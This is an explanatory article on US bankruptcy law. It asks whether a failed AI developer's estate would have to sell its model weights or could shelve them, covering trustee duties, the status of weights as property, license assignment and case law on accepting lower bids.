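# Would bankruptcy halt a failed AI developer's work? The duty to maximize estate value and the sale of model weights

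## Bankruptcy and the argument that it sells AI models instead of shelving them

Bankruptcy is the legal procedure through which a company that cannot pay its debts deals with all its creditors at once, in a single court. In the United States, specialist judges apply federal rules set out in the Bankruptcy Code, title 11 of the United States Code. When an artificial intelligence (AI) developer goes bankrupt, its most valuable asset may be a trained model, and some people would rather see a dangerous model locked away than sold. But whoever runs the bankrupt company must raise as much money as possible for its creditors, usually by selling its assets. People disagree about whether that duty ever permits shelving the model.

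### How a company goes through bankruptcy

A case begins when the company, or sometimes a group of its creditors, files a petition. The filing creates an *estate*, in effect a temporary legal owner of everything the company had at that moment, "wherever located and by whomever held" in the words of the U.S. Code's *Property of the estate* (2011). The filing also triggers an *automatic stay*, which the U.S. Courts' *Bankruptcy Basics Glossary* defines as an injunction that stops lawsuits, foreclosures and other collection activity against the debtor. A creditor can no longer seize the company's servers on its own and must wait with the other creditors for the estate to pay out.

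A business can file under either of two chapters of the Code. In Chapter 7, a *trustee*, who is a private individual or firm, takes control, sells the assets and distributes the money. The business normally closes, though the court may let the trustee run it for a limited period if creditors would gain, as Justia's *The Role of the Case Trustee in Chapter 7* explains. Chapter 11 is meant for reorganization, and the company usually keeps operating while it negotiates a plan with its creditors. The creditors vote on the plan, and the court then decides whether to confirm it. A case can also end in conversion to Chapter 7, or in dismissal, which returns the property to the company.

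The two chapters also put different people in charge. In Chapter 11 the old management normally stays on as *debtor in possession*, with nearly all the powers and duties of a trustee. A court can replace it with a trustee for fraud, dishonesty, incompetence or gross mismanagement, or where the change would serve creditors and owners, but the U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11* says this is rare. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bankruptcy Players Outline* says that anyone who wants a trustee has the difficult task of showing that management is "corrupt or hopelessly incompetent". So the executives who built a model will often be the ones who propose what happens to it after the company fails.

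The *US Trustee* is someone else again, despite the name. This is a Justice Department officer who supervises bankruptcy cases in a region and does not run any one estate. According to the U.S. Trustee Program's *About the United States Trustee Program*, the office appoints and oversees more than 1,000 private trustees, monitors Chapter 11 companies, forms committees of unsecured creditors where it can, and may speak on any issue in any case. It has no financial stake in the outcome. (In Alabama and North Carolina, court officials known as bankruptcy administrators do the same job.)

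### Who gets the money

The estate pays out money in a fixed order. Secured creditors come first. They are lenders with a *lien*, a right to take or sell particular assets if the company does not pay, and they receive the proceeds of those assets. Claims to which Congress has given priority come next. For a company, the main one is the cost of the case itself, including the fees of the trustee, lawyers and other advisers. The U.S. Code ranks these "administrative expenses" behind only family support debts, which a company does not have. Certain wages and taxes follow. General unsecured creditors, such as suppliers, landlords, customers owed refunds and people injured by the product, come after that. Owners are last and receive nothing until everyone above them has been paid in full.

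In Chapter 7, the U.S. Code's *Distribution of property of the estate* ranks fines and punitive damages behind ordinary unsecured claims, so a regulator would collect a penalty from a reckless developer only after suppliers and victims had been paid. If the money runs out partway through a class, everyone in that class gets the same fraction of what they claimed.

Suppose a failed developer's assets sell for $500 million, $400 million of it for the model. A lender with a lien on everything has a claim of $300 million, the bankruptcy case costs $50 million, and unsecured creditors claim $1.5 billion. After the lender and the advisers collect in full, $150 million is left for the unsecured creditors, or ten cents on the dollar, and the owners get nothing. If the model is not sold, the assets bring in only $100 million. The lender takes all of it and is still $200 million short, and no one else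 receives anything.

A judge could not order a different division just because they thought the public interest required it. In *Czyzewski v. Jevic Holding Corp* (2017), a bankruptcy court had dismissed a Chapter 11 case while sending money to secured and general unsecured creditors and skipping the dissenting creditors ranked between them. The US Supreme Court held that a court cannot do this unless the creditors who lose by it consent. A Chapter 11 plan is somewhat more flexible, but departing from the ranking still depends on the agreement of those it hurts.

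### Model weights, and what it would mean to freeze them

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs are what its developers want. The finished numbers are the *model weights*, which the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* calls the fundamental numerical parameters that define a model's behavior. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips and software can run the model.

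Producing weights is expensive. New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a policy report on failing banks and AI companies, gives a reported figure of roughly $100 million for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and estimates in the billions for its successors. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset*, even a model that a company has only adapted to a specialist field can represent tens of millions of dollars of computing and labor, and may be the most valuable single asset in the estate. But copying and storing weights costs almost nothing. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive. A buyer can therefore receive the model for the cost of a file transfer, without paying to train it again, and one surviving copy is enough to restart the work.

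The weights are rarely the only asset in an AI company's estate. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, an alert from another law firm, Baker Donelson, lists others that the estate may include: an underlying model, which the company often licenses from someone else, the datasets for training and testing, the software that trains and serves the model, and the material the model has generated. Each raises its own questions of ownership. But anyone hoping to stop a particular system would need to control the weights, because a new owner who had only the datasets and software would still have to pay for training.

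"Halting" a developer can mean any of three things. The company could stop *training*, so that its models get no more capable. It could stop *deployment*, so that customers and staff can no longer use its existing models. Or someone could keep the *weights* from everyone, including the developer's successors. Companies' safety policies already separate some of these. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares a dozen companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and treats the security of weights and the conditions for halting deployment as separate kinds of commitment.

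A bankrupt company may stop training and switch off its service within days, but this is not a *freeze* if the weights remain intact on an ordinary server. In a freeze, the weights are put into secure storage or destroyed, and no one runs or develops the model. Stored weights could in principle be used again, and they need a custodian for as long as they exist. Destroyed weights need no custodian or funding, provided that no other copy survives. If the developer has already published the weights, a bankruptcy court cannot freeze the model.

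### Why people look to insolvency law

*A frontier AI company should shut down*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI risk write, urges any one of the leading developers to close and to announce that it does not know how to make the technology safe. The proposal concerns a solvent company that chooses to close. Commenters discussed whether shareholders would sue. One view was that Anthropic might win such a lawsuit because of how it is structured, while Google probably would not, and that even after a victory in court, the US government would demand the weights, chips and research for national security reasons.

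Insolvency seems to avoid part of this. The owners are paid last and often have nothing left to defend. A court already supervises the company, one fiduciary controls all its property, and in Chapter 7 operations normally cease. Bankruptcy routinely winds up failed companies and needs no new statute or agency, so it is an understandable choice for someone looking for an orderly way to retire a dangerous developer.

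An AI disaster could also bankrupt the developer responsible. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of liability for AI disasters, finds it very plausible, based on the valuations then available, that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would force most AI startups into bankruptcy. Their assets are mostly intangible, and victims would probably recover only part of their losses. Anthropic was a possible exception because it might be able to raise more money. If that is right, the developer whose model has just done great harm is also the one most likely to have its model in a bankruptcy estate, with the victims among its creditors. Some campaigners look instead to a crash in AI investment, which they expect would weaken developers and open the way to tighter rules.

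New Consensus argues that an ordinary liquidation would sell a failed AI provider's weights to the highest bidder, possibly a foreign adversary or a surviving technology giant, and abruptly cut off the hospitals and power grids that rely on the service. It proposes a public receiver, modeled on the one for failed banks, to keep the system running in public hands. The receiver could "freeze" the weights, which here means preventing anyone from deleting them, and could override a company's own rules for destroying data on insolvency. Advocates of shelving the models can thus agree with New Consensus that bankruptcy would lead to a sale, even though they want the models to stop running.

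Courts have had few chances to decide who is right. Baker Donelson identifies the Chapter 7 case of Builder.ai's parent company, filed in Delaware in June 2025, as the first prominent AI insolvency of the current cycle. But the case was largely about allegations that the company had misrepresented its AI, and it did little to settle how judges will treat model weights.

### The argument in six premises

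The case for thinking that bankruptcy sells models instead of shelving them can be set out as follows.

1. **The weights are estate property that can be sold.** Filing sweeps everything the company owns into the estate, and a file of weights is among the things it owns.
2. **Those in charge must maximize value for creditors.** The duty binds a Chapter 7 trustee and a debtor in possession alike, whatever either of them thinks about the dangers of AI.
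3. **A sale pays creditors more than a freeze.** A buyer hands over money. A sealed or deleted file brings in none, and sealing it may add a storage bill.
4. **Courts approve such sales.** Selling a company's main asset outside the ordinary course of business takes a judge's permission, under section 363 of the Code, and judges commonly grant it.
5. **No outside law stops them.** Nothing in the rules on privacy, national security, competition or AI itself forbids the transfer.
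6. **The buyer carries the work on.** Someone who pays a large sum for a model does so in order to run it, improve it or build on it.

*Conclusion:* bankruptcy moves the work to a new owner and does not halt it.

The first three premises establish an obligation to sell, the next two remove the obstacles to a sale, and the sixth links the sale to the work continuing. Without the sixth, the argument would prove only that the weights are sold. The buyer might want the engineers or the customer list and never use the weights.

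A flaw elsewhere in the argument would not automatically halt the work either. If the weights turned out to be unsaleable, someone would still hold them. If a regulator blocked one buyer, the estate could look for another. Someone who hopes to use bankruptcy to halt the work must therefore find a flaw that would lead to the weights being sealed or destroyed. The creditors must also either accept the loss or be paid from another source.

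## Whether model weights are property the estate can sell

The argument begins with the claim that the weights belong to the estate and that whoever runs it can sell them. Ownership is the easier part to establish. Section 541 of the U.S. Code's bankruptcy title defines the estate to include "all legal or equitable interests of the debtor in property". According to the Senate report on the section, this includes intangible property, which clearly covers a file of weights. The section also covers the product of estate property and anything the estate acquires later, so if the company kept training the model during the case, the improved model would belong to the estate too.

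A developer cannot easily use a contract to keep its weights out of the estate. Suppose it has promised an investor that the weights will pass to a charity if it becomes insolvent. Under section 541(c)(1), the weights enter the estate despite any term that restricts their transfer or takes them away because of insolvency or a bankruptcy filing.

The estate gets no more rights than the company had and is bound by the same limits. Francis Morency, a bankruptcy lawyer writing in the ABI Journal (2026), draws this rule from the Supreme Court's decision in *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019) and applies it to AI. If the company held the weights in trust for someone else, the estate receives only legal title, not the right to benefit from them. A bankrupt tax-exempt charity can transfer property to a for-profit buyer only under the conditions that would have applied without the bankruptcy.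 That restriction would not cover weights that belong to a charity's for-profit subsidiary.

### What a buyer would be paying for

A buyer of model weights probably gets weaker rights than a buyer of a patent or a song's copyright, who can stop other people from using the invention or song. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that copyright does not cover most weights. US copyright requires a human author, and the Copyright Office looks for a person who had creative control over the work and actually formed its expressive elements. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but nobody picks the billions of individual numbers. Henderson and Lemley add that weights are functional, and the Copyright Act excludes methods of operation in any form.

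Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from compiled software, which courts protect even though it is also a long string of numbers that people cannot read. They argue that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. A legal blog post, Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, is more open to treating high-level control of training as authorship, but finds the functional objection harder to overcome. Developers could try to claim the weights as a compilation of their training data, but they scraped much of that data from other people, and the United States has no separate right in databases. Patents do not help, because a bare set of numbers is not patentable. The law firm Sidley Austin, which wrote the US chapters of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, found no US decision as of mid-2026 that squarely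 established copyright in weights.

Weights can still be sold, because trade secret law provides much of the protection that copyright may not. Information qualifies as a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not have it and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Closed weights fit this description well. The owner can sue a thief, or an employee who leaves with a copy, but not a rival who independently develops something just as good. The Bankruptcy Code's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, as *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* points out, so weights can qualify under it without copyright.

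The price of closed weights therefore depends on keeping them secret throughout the bankruptcy. Whoever runs the estate must keep paying for access controls and monitoring while money is short and staff are leaving. Bidders will want to test the model, and the safe way is to let them query it without giving them a copy. If an engineer posted the weights online, the estate could sue the engineer, but bidders could download the weights instead of buying them. The estate would lose most of the sale price, and a freeze would no longer be possible.

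A rival may not need the weights file, because it can train a new model on the answers of an existing one, a method called *distillation*. Henderson and Lemley give the example of Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers built by starting from Meta's open weights and querying one of OpenAI's models. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out the legal dispute over rivals who do this through ordinary paid access. This resembles buying a product and taking it apart, which trade secret law allows. But the owner sold only answers, not the model, and the rival is after abilities that may have cost billions of dollars to develop. If courts side with the rivals, competitors may have gained some of a failed developer's technical lead before it filed for bankruptcy, and bidders would pay less for what remained.

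### What the developer owns and what it only uses

Many companies that sell AI products do not own the model inside them. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues describe two common arrangements in *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (2026). In one, the company has *fine-tuned* another developer's closed model, which means training it further for a narrower task. The company holds the resulting files but only licenses the original model. In the other, the company has no model and pays to query one that a vendor runs. Chafetz and colleagues deliberately leave out developers that train and run their own models, the case that matters most for a freeze.

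Fine-tuning can produce a complete set of altered weights or a small add-on file that works only with the original model. Either way, a buyer needs permission to use both the original model and the company's changes.

A finished model does not consult its training data when it runs, so a buyer without rights to licensed data should still be able to operate it, although Morency suggests that the buyer might not. The model does need software, but Henderson and Lemley note that this is usually simple to rewrite. Without the data, the buyer could not retrain the model on it, and a product that looks up licensed documents while answering questions would get worse. A data license is a bigger danger if its terms cover the trained model itself. Some licenses restrict commercial use of anything developed with the data, and Chafetz and colleagues note that this issue has not yet come up directly for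 AI training. Chambers advises the parties to agree in advance what happens to existing models when a data license ends, such as whether the developer must retire or retrain them.

When a developer rents its computing, the chips belong to the cloud provider, and the estate has at most a contract to use them. A buyer with its own data centers would not need that contract.

### Contracts that need the other side's consent

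Licenses and cloud agreements are usually *executory contracts*, under which both sides still have duties to perform. Section 365 of the Code lets a trustee or debtor in possession, with the court's approval, *reject* a burdensome contract or *assume* a useful one, which commits the estate to performing it. The estate can then *assign* the assumed contract to a buyer. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Executory Contracts under 365* sums up the requirements for assumption as "cure and assure", meaning that the estate must remedy past defaults and show that it will perform in future. To assign the contract, it must also show that the buyer will perform. A clause forbidding assignment does not normally prevent the estate from assuming or assigning the contract.

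There is an important exception in section 365(c)(1), which lets the other party to a contract refuse a substitute if some law outside bankruptcy excuses it from dealing with one. In the institute's example, a festival that has booked Metallica need not accept a different act because the band has gone bankrupt. Patent and copyright law excuse the licensor in this way for *non-exclusive* licenses, which let the owner license others too. An exclusive licensee is closer to being an owner, and a ruling quoted in the IPL Newsletter (2002) allowed exclusive copyright licensees to transfer their rights freely.

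Courts disagree about how far the veto goes, because the provision states that a trustee "may not assume or assign" such a contract. The leading case for a literal reading is *In re Catapult Entertainment* (1999), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Catapult ran an online gaming network on patents licensed from Stephen Perlman. It planned to leave Chapter 11 as a subsidiary of another company, under a plan that would have paid its creditors and owners about $14 million in cash, notes and securities. Perlman objected, and the court held that a debtor cannot keep a license even for itself if the law would bar assigning it to a hypothetical third party. The Third, Fourth and Eleventh Circuits also use this *hypothetical test*. The Fourth Circuit applied it in *In re Sunterra* (2004) to a company that only wanted to keep using its licensed software (Singer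 2026, *Monopoly Meets Marketplace*).

The First Circuit, in New England, applies an *actual test* and asks whether the licensor would really have to deal with someone new. In *Institut Pasteur v. Cambridge Biotech* (1997), it let a bankrupt company keep its patent licenses while selling its stock to bioMérieux, a competitor of the licensor, because the licensee would still be the same company under new owners. Most lower courts outside the four hypothetical-test circuits agree. In *In re Footstar* (2005), a New York bankruptcy court took a third position, that a debtor in possession can keep such a contract but a trustee cannot. The Supreme Court declined to settle the matter in 2009. Justice Kennedy wrote separately that neither main test was entirely satisfactory, and that the hypothetical test gives licensors a windfall because they can take back rights they have sold and resell them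 at a higher price.

The split matters less for a sale of weights than for a reorganization. Under all three readings, an estate cannot transfer a non-exclusive patent or copyright license to a buyer if the licensor objects. The readings differ on whether the company can keep the license, and therefore on whether an acquirer can avoid the licensor's veto by buying the company's stock instead of its assets. Buying the stock worked in New England. It would probably fail in California, where most of the leading US developers have their headquarters, and in Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit.

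Careful license drafting can prevent this problem. In *Crivella Holdings v. MeSearch Media Technologies* (2025), a Pennsylvania court applied the hypothetical test to a software patent license that allowed assignment to a "successor in interest". It ruled that the licensor could not object because it had already agreed to deal with a new licensee.

The licensor's veto in these cases comes from patent or copyright law, so it may not cover model weights. If weights carry no copyright, the owner of a licensed model would have to base the veto on a patent, copyright in the accompanying code or trade secret law. Without any such basis, a ban on assignment would presumably be an ordinary contract term, which section 365 overrides.

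Section 365 also matters when the failed developer granted the license. Singer explains that section 365(n) gives licensees certain rights to continue using intellectual property after a bankrupt licensor rejects the agreement. A cloud company with a licensed copy of a frontier model might therefore keep running it even if the estate sealed its own copy.

### Three failed developers

If a frontier developer trained its own model and never released the weights, its bankruptcy estate includes them, and no outside licensor can veto a sale. A buyer would have the weights to itself for as long as it could keep them secret, so a sale could bring in a great deal of money. The first premise therefore holds most firmly for the kind of company whose model people would most want to freeze.

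An application company is in a weaker position because its estate may have no weights to sell. For example, if the company sells a legal research assistant that sends queries to a vendor's model, the estate can offer the company's code, data and customer list, but not the model. The vendor's model will keep running whatever happens to the company.

If the company instead fine-tuned a closed model under a non-exclusive license, it has the resulting weights but may need the licensor's consent to transfer them. If so, the licensor can refuse, charge for its consent, or buy the weights cheaply because nobody else can buy them without its permission. Even a refusal would shelve only the adapted version, since the licensor still has the original.

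The company might also have fine-tuned an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published the weights. A buyer can then usually get the original from the same public source, so the estate is selling only its own improvements. But according to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), some open-weight licenses prohibit using the model to develop a competing one, and a few require anyone who adapts it to offer the result on the same open terms. A ban on competing models would put off bidders who train their own, and a requirement to offer the adapted model on open terms could leave the estate with little to sell.

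The last company published its own weights before it failed. The estate could auction its copy, but no one has a reason to bid for a file that is free to download. The right to enforce the license might be worth something, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that many of these licenses are enforceable without copyright, and people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. An unreleased successor might attract a buyer, because its weights would still be secret and the estate could sell them just as a frontier developer's estate could.

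### Lenders with a claim on the weights

Chafetz and colleagues point out that a lender's right to be paid first from the sale of the weights depends on whether the company owns the model and whether a lien can attach to it. Lenders usually take a lien on all of a company's assets, including intangible ones, and protect it by filing a public notice under state law. If the lender doesn't file the notice, a trustee can generally set the lien aside.

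Whether the lien covers the model can make a large difference to what creditors recover. In the earlier example, a lender with a $300 million lien on everything collected in full, and unsecured creditors received ten cents on the dollar. Suppose instead that the lien covers only the $100 million of other assets, not the $400 million model. The lender takes the $100 million and joins the unsecured creditors for the remaining $200 million. After the costs of the case, $350 million is left for $1.7 billion of claims, or about 21 cents on the dollar. The lender and the other creditors would contest the lien, but all of them would want the model sold.

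Bankruptcy can add another such lender. A company in Chapter 11 often has to borrow to keep operating, and it typically offers nearly all its assets as security. A new lender that relied on the weights as security would object to a freeze as strongly as the old one. Chafetz and colleagues expect companies to struggle to borrow at all when ownership of the model is uncertain.

### Disputed training data

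Copyright owners have brought more than 70 lawsuits over AI training, according to a count that Morency cites. When a developer trains a model on pirated books, the books' copyright owners do not gain title to the weights. They may have a right to damages, and possibly a right to stop people from using the model. Only the second right would be enforceable against a buyer of the weights.

Damages for past copying are a claim against the bankrupt company, and copyright owners would normally rank equally with its other unsecured creditors. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, a defense that permits some unlicensed copying, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for about $1.5 billion. Courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company willfully infringed,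 so 300,000 books could in theory produce a claim of $45 billion. A claim that large would not prevent the sale, but in the example above it would leave the other unsecured creditors with less than one cent on the dollar.

Stopping the use of the model is harder, because the authors would probably have to show that the weights are an infringing copy. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) concludes that the Copyright Act does not settle whether they are, though a work might count as "fixed" in the weights if someone can reliably reproduce it from them. Chambers also treats the question as open and distinguishes models that have memorized protected works from those that have not. If a court found that a model contained infringing copies, the dispute would come close to a flaw in title, because the buyer could infringe by copying the file onto its servers and a judge might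 even order the model deleted.

More often, authors' copyright claims over the training data will reduce the price. Sidley Austin's lawyers observe that a model is harder to sell if its developer cannot document where the training data came from, and that buyers ask for warranties and indemnities to cover the risk. A solvent seller can promise to pay the buyer's losses if the authors win. An estate that is about to distribute all its money cannot make that promise credibly, so bidders will offer less. Creditors would then give up less if someone sealed the model instead of selling it.

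## What the duty to maximize value requires, and who can waive it

The ability to sell the weights does not create a duty to sell them, so the argument needs that duty as a second premise. Section 704(a)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code requires a Chapter 7 trustee to "collect and reduce to money the property of the estate" and to close the estate as quickly as the best interests of the parties allow. The Senate report on the section describes this as the trustee's principal duty. Neither text requires the trustee to get the highest possible price.

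Courts and officials added the duty to maximize value. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Handbook for Chapter 7 Trustees* (2012) tells trustees to "maximize and expedite dividends to creditors", meaning payments on their claims. The handbook sets out the US Trustee Program's views and does not claim to be a full statement of the law. The usual judicial source is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985), a dispute over whether the trustee of a failed commodity broker could waive the company's attorney-client privilege. While listing a trustee's powers and duties, the Court mentioned a duty "to maximize the value of the estate" and cited section 704. Nobody in the case had proposed giving up money, so the justices did not have to consider when a trustee might do so.

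Section 1106 carries several of the duties in section 704 into Chapter 11, but not the duty to reduce property to money, as Hampson (2025) points out in *Bankruptcy Fiduciaries*. A Chapter 11 trustee must instead investigate the company and file a plan, or report why the court should dismiss or convert the case. Section 1107 gives a debtor in possession the trustee's powers and most of the trustee's duties, but not the duty to investigate itself. In Chapter 11, the Code therefore does not require the managers of a bankrupt AI developer to turn its model into cash.

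In *Weintraub*, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that the directors of a debtor in possession "bear essentially the same fiduciary obligation" as a trustee. A court in New York, quoted in Debtwire's *They’re not over until the court says they’re over*, called the directors' duty to maximize value "Bankruptcy 101". Scholars disagree about this duty. Hampson would confine it to Chapter 7 and replace it, in a reorganization, with a duty to preserve the estate while the parties negotiate a plan. Lubben (2024), in *Taking Corporate Bankruptcy Fiduciary Duties Seriously*, would have directors pursue value more actively, for the estate as a whole and not just for its senior lenders. On Hampson's view, a board could refuse a quick sale of the weights but could not delete them, because that would destroy what the creditors are supposed to negotiate over.

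Neither version of the duty is owed to the public. The Handbook lists all classes of creditors as beneficiaries, plus the debtor if anything is left over, and *Weintraub* includes shareholders. People whom a model might harm are on neither list, unless it has already harmed them and they have a claim.

Congress has lifted the duty to sell in at least one setting, the failure of a securities brokerage, but has made no such exception for AI developers. Under the U.S. Code, a failed brokerage's trustee "may, but shall have no duty to, reduce to money" the securities in the estate, because the trustee's job is to return securities to customers as far as possible.

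### How creditors enforce the duty

A judge must approve any sale of the weights, but a fiduciary who does not sell needs no one's permission. It is then up to the creditors to act. In Chapter 7 they can ask the court to remove the trustee. In Chapter 11 they can ask the court to replace the management with a trustee or to convert the case to Chapter 7, where section 704(a)(1) applies in full.

A Chapter 7 trustee has personal reasons to comply. Every trustee must post a bond guaranteeing faithful performance, and the US Trustee can suspend a trustee or stop assigning new cases. Hampson reports that several scholars consider such discipline stronger and faster than a lawsuit. Creditors can sue a trustee personally, but they generally need permission from the court that appointed the trustee, and courts disagree about whether ordinary negligence is enough for liability. The First Circuit gives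 a trustee absolute immunity for actions that the court explicitly approved after full disclosure. A trustee who wanted to keep a model off the market would therefore be wise to seek court approval first. One who deleted a $400 million asset without approval would lack that immunity and would have trouble arguing that the deletion was merely negligent.

The directors of a debtor in possession have less to fear from the duty itself, which Lubben describes as "frequently stated, yet rarely applied". Once a company is bankrupt, any claim against its directors for breach of duty belongs to the estate, which the directors control. Creditors can bring the claim only with the court's permission. Directors also commonly ask the court to release them from liability when it approves a sale or a plan.

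In practice, lenders may put more pressure on a company to sell than the duty does. Lubben describes how, from the mid-1990s, secured lenders learned to use their leverage to compel a quick sale before creditors had voted on any plan. A company that borrows to get through Chapter 11 often accepts a sale timetable as a condition of the loan. If a developer has agreed to auction its model within 60 days, its directors' views about AI safety will matter much less than the risk of running out of cash after that deadline.

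When a dispute does reach a judge, the usual test is the *business judgment* standard. In *In re Island Gastroenterology Consultants, P.C.* (2026), for example, a Long Island medical practice proposed to sell nearly everything it had, for about $860,000, to a company controlled by the son of one of its owners. A former owner with a claim of $17.8 million objected. The practice's restructuring officer had approached hospitals and other medical groups, but none had bid. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of New York approved the sale, explaining that once the seller gives a good business reason, the law presumes that the decision was informed, honest and made in good faith.

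Other courts use stronger language. The Third Circuit has called overcoming the presumption a "near-Herculean task" that requires proof of irrationality or inattention. Hampson thinks bankruptcy judges scrutinize decisions somewhat more than this suggests, particularly when a decision affects the whole reorganization. In his example, a court would almost certainly let a company outside bankruptcy shut down a production line, but a bankruptcy judge would examine the decision slightly more closely.

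Switching off a loss-making chatbot would probably get the same treatment. The standard seems less likely to protect a decision to seal the company's most valuable asset. The presumption covers directors' judgments about what is good for the estate, and directors who give up $400 million to protect strangers are not making that kind of judgment. They would have a stronger case if they had a financial reason, such as the only serious bidder insisting on promises that would expose the estate to lawsuits. But such a reason would no longer hold once a bidder offered better terms.

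### Taking less than the highest bid

An estate does not always have to accept the highest offer. The usual standard requires it to accept the "highest or otherwise best" offer, a phrase that does not appear in the Bankruptcy Code. Hampson traces the phrase to old state-law disputes over sales by trustees and executors, and bankruptcy courts adopted it widely in the 1980s.

Some courts require a Chapter 7 trustee to accept the highest monetary bid, a rule for which Hampson cites *In re Flannery* (1981), from Pennsylvania. An Arkansas court replied in *In re Landscape Properties* (1988) that this rule assumes the offers are otherwise comparable. Even judges who consider separately whether a bid is "best" are usually concerned with the risk that the buyer will not pay. In the cases Hampson collects, the highest bidders had reserved the right to withdraw, or there was reason to doubt that they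 had the money.

The drugstore chain Rite Aid relied on this in its second bankruptcy. A bidder won the auction for its Thrifty Ice Cream business with an offer of $19.2 million, and a rival then offered $20.05 million. Rite Aid kept the lower bid because the winner had paid a $4 million non-refundable deposit, while the rival had not shown that it could finance the purchase. The judge deferred to the company, although its choice brought the estate about 4 percent less. At the genetic testing company 23andMe, a bidder led by the former chief executive returned after the auction and offered $305 million, against a winning bid of $256 million. The company reopened the bidding, citing its fiduciary duties, and the late offer won. The parties had agreed on new bidding rules, so the judge never decided whether the company could have refused. Debtwire concludes that the size of a late bid is arguably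 the most important factor, and that fiduciaries will find a very large one hard to refuse.

The best authority for putting the public ahead of price is *In re United Healthcare System*, a 1997 decision by a federal district court in New Jersey. United, a nonprofit close to shutting down, ran the Children's Hospital of New Jersey in Newark. Its board chose to sell to St. Barnabas, the only bidder that had committed to keeping the children's hospital open. A losing bidder then raised its offer, and the bankruptcy judge refused to approve the sale to St. Barnabas, finding that choosing a lower bid was not sound business judgment. The district court reversed. According to Sherman (2006), whose firm represented St. Barnabas, the court reasoned that when a case so clearly involves public health, access to medical care should come before creditors' financial interests. It also said that federal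 courts should defer to the state health commissioner about what public health required.

The United case offers limited support for freezing a model by having the court defer to a government safety agency in place of the health commissioner. New Jersey's commissioner had power over who could run a hospital, and St. Barnabas needed the state's licenses. United's board also had a duty to the hospital's charitable mission, and *When Cash Might Not Be King* (Ferdinands and Dutson, 2017) reports that the district court faulted the bankruptcy judge for overlooking it. No one proposed that United not sell at all, and the creditors still received the price that St. Barnabas had agreed to pay.

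A later judge was more cautious. In *In re HHH Choices Health Plan, LLC*, Wiles (2016) had to choose between two buyers for a bankrupt nonprofit retirement community north of New York City. The board preferred Bethel, which would keep providing nursing care on the site. The creditors' committee preferred Focus, which offered about $1 million more in cash. One argument was that residents and other beneficiaries of a charity should rank behind creditors, as shareholders would. Wiles noted that creditors might otherwise become "involuntary donors" to a cause. A letter from the state attorney general suggested that the mission came first. Wiles rejected both positions because New York's statute on nonprofit sales requires both fair terms and attention to the corporation's purposes, and he decided to weigh all the considerations together.

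Bethel won largely because its victory cost the creditors little. Wiles found the difference to general unsecured creditors "negligible, at most", and the largest of them had told him the same. He gave slight weight to the better chance that Bethel would rehire the staff. He wrote that he might have weighed matters differently if the financial effects had been larger. A freeze would cost creditors far more, $400 million in the earlier example.

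Both sellers were nonprofits, and the Code has had special rules for nonprofits' asset sales since 2005. Most AI developers are ordinary for-profit companies or *benefit corporations*, for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. Anthropic is a benefit corporation under Delaware law. Hampson argues that the balancing duty survives bankruptcy. He relies partly on 28 U.S.C. § 959(b), which requires a trustee or debtor in possession to manage property according to state law, as its owner would have to. In his example, the Chapter 11 trustee of a delivery company that promised to protect the environment should keep running its clean but expensive trucks while the parties negotiate.

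By the same reasoning, the trustee of a developer that promised safe AI might keep its model locked up during the case. Hampson concedes that this is uncertain, because section 959(b) may cover only duties to outsiders, such as environmental rules, and courts disagree about whether it applies in Chapter 7. He also accepts that a company's public benefit cannot override the protections for secured creditors or the rules for approving sales and plans. Delaware's statute raises a further problem because it requires directors to balance the public benefit against stockholders' financial interests. In an insolvent company the stockholders usually have nothing left, and the statute does not clearly permit directors to spend the creditors' money instead.

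### A trustee who thinks the model is dangerous

A Chapter 7 trustee who concludes from the developer's safety tests that nobody should have the model could decline the appointment or resign, but the US Trustee would appoint someone else with the same duty. The developer could not arrange for a sympathetic trustee either, because the US Trustee normally assigns cases by blind rotation, partly to prevent "trustee shopping". An unusual case can justify an exception.

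The Handbook tells trustees to pay immediate attention to property that may endanger public health or safety, and Hazard (2012), in *Control, Preservation, and Sale of Estate Assets for the Benefit of Creditors*, advises them to take all possible precautions and consult the authorities before abandoning it. Both are describing property of no value to the estate, such as a contaminated site that would cost more to clean than it could sell for, whereas a frontier model could be dangerous and worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The Handbook also requires trustees to abandon property that exposes the estate to an uninsurable liability greater than the property's value. But abandonment would release the weights from the estate without sealing them, and a sale would remove the same risk to the estate and bring in money.

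A lender, rather than the trustee, may end up deciding whether to sell the weights. If the lender's lien is larger than the price the model would bring, a sale would normally leave nothing for the other creditors, and the Handbook generally requires the trustee to abandon the model unless the lender agrees to share the proceeds. The lender could then take the weights under its lien and sell them itself, and it owes no duty to the estate or to the public.

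A worried trustee still has some options. Section 704(a)(1) requires the trustee to close the estate only as quickly as the parties' interests allow, so the trustee could take time to tell the government what the estate holds and ask the court for instructions. If two bids were close, the trustee could recommend the buyer with better security and cite *HHH Choices*. But refusing to sell a valuable model to anyone would conflict with the statute's text, and a creditor who objected would very likely win.

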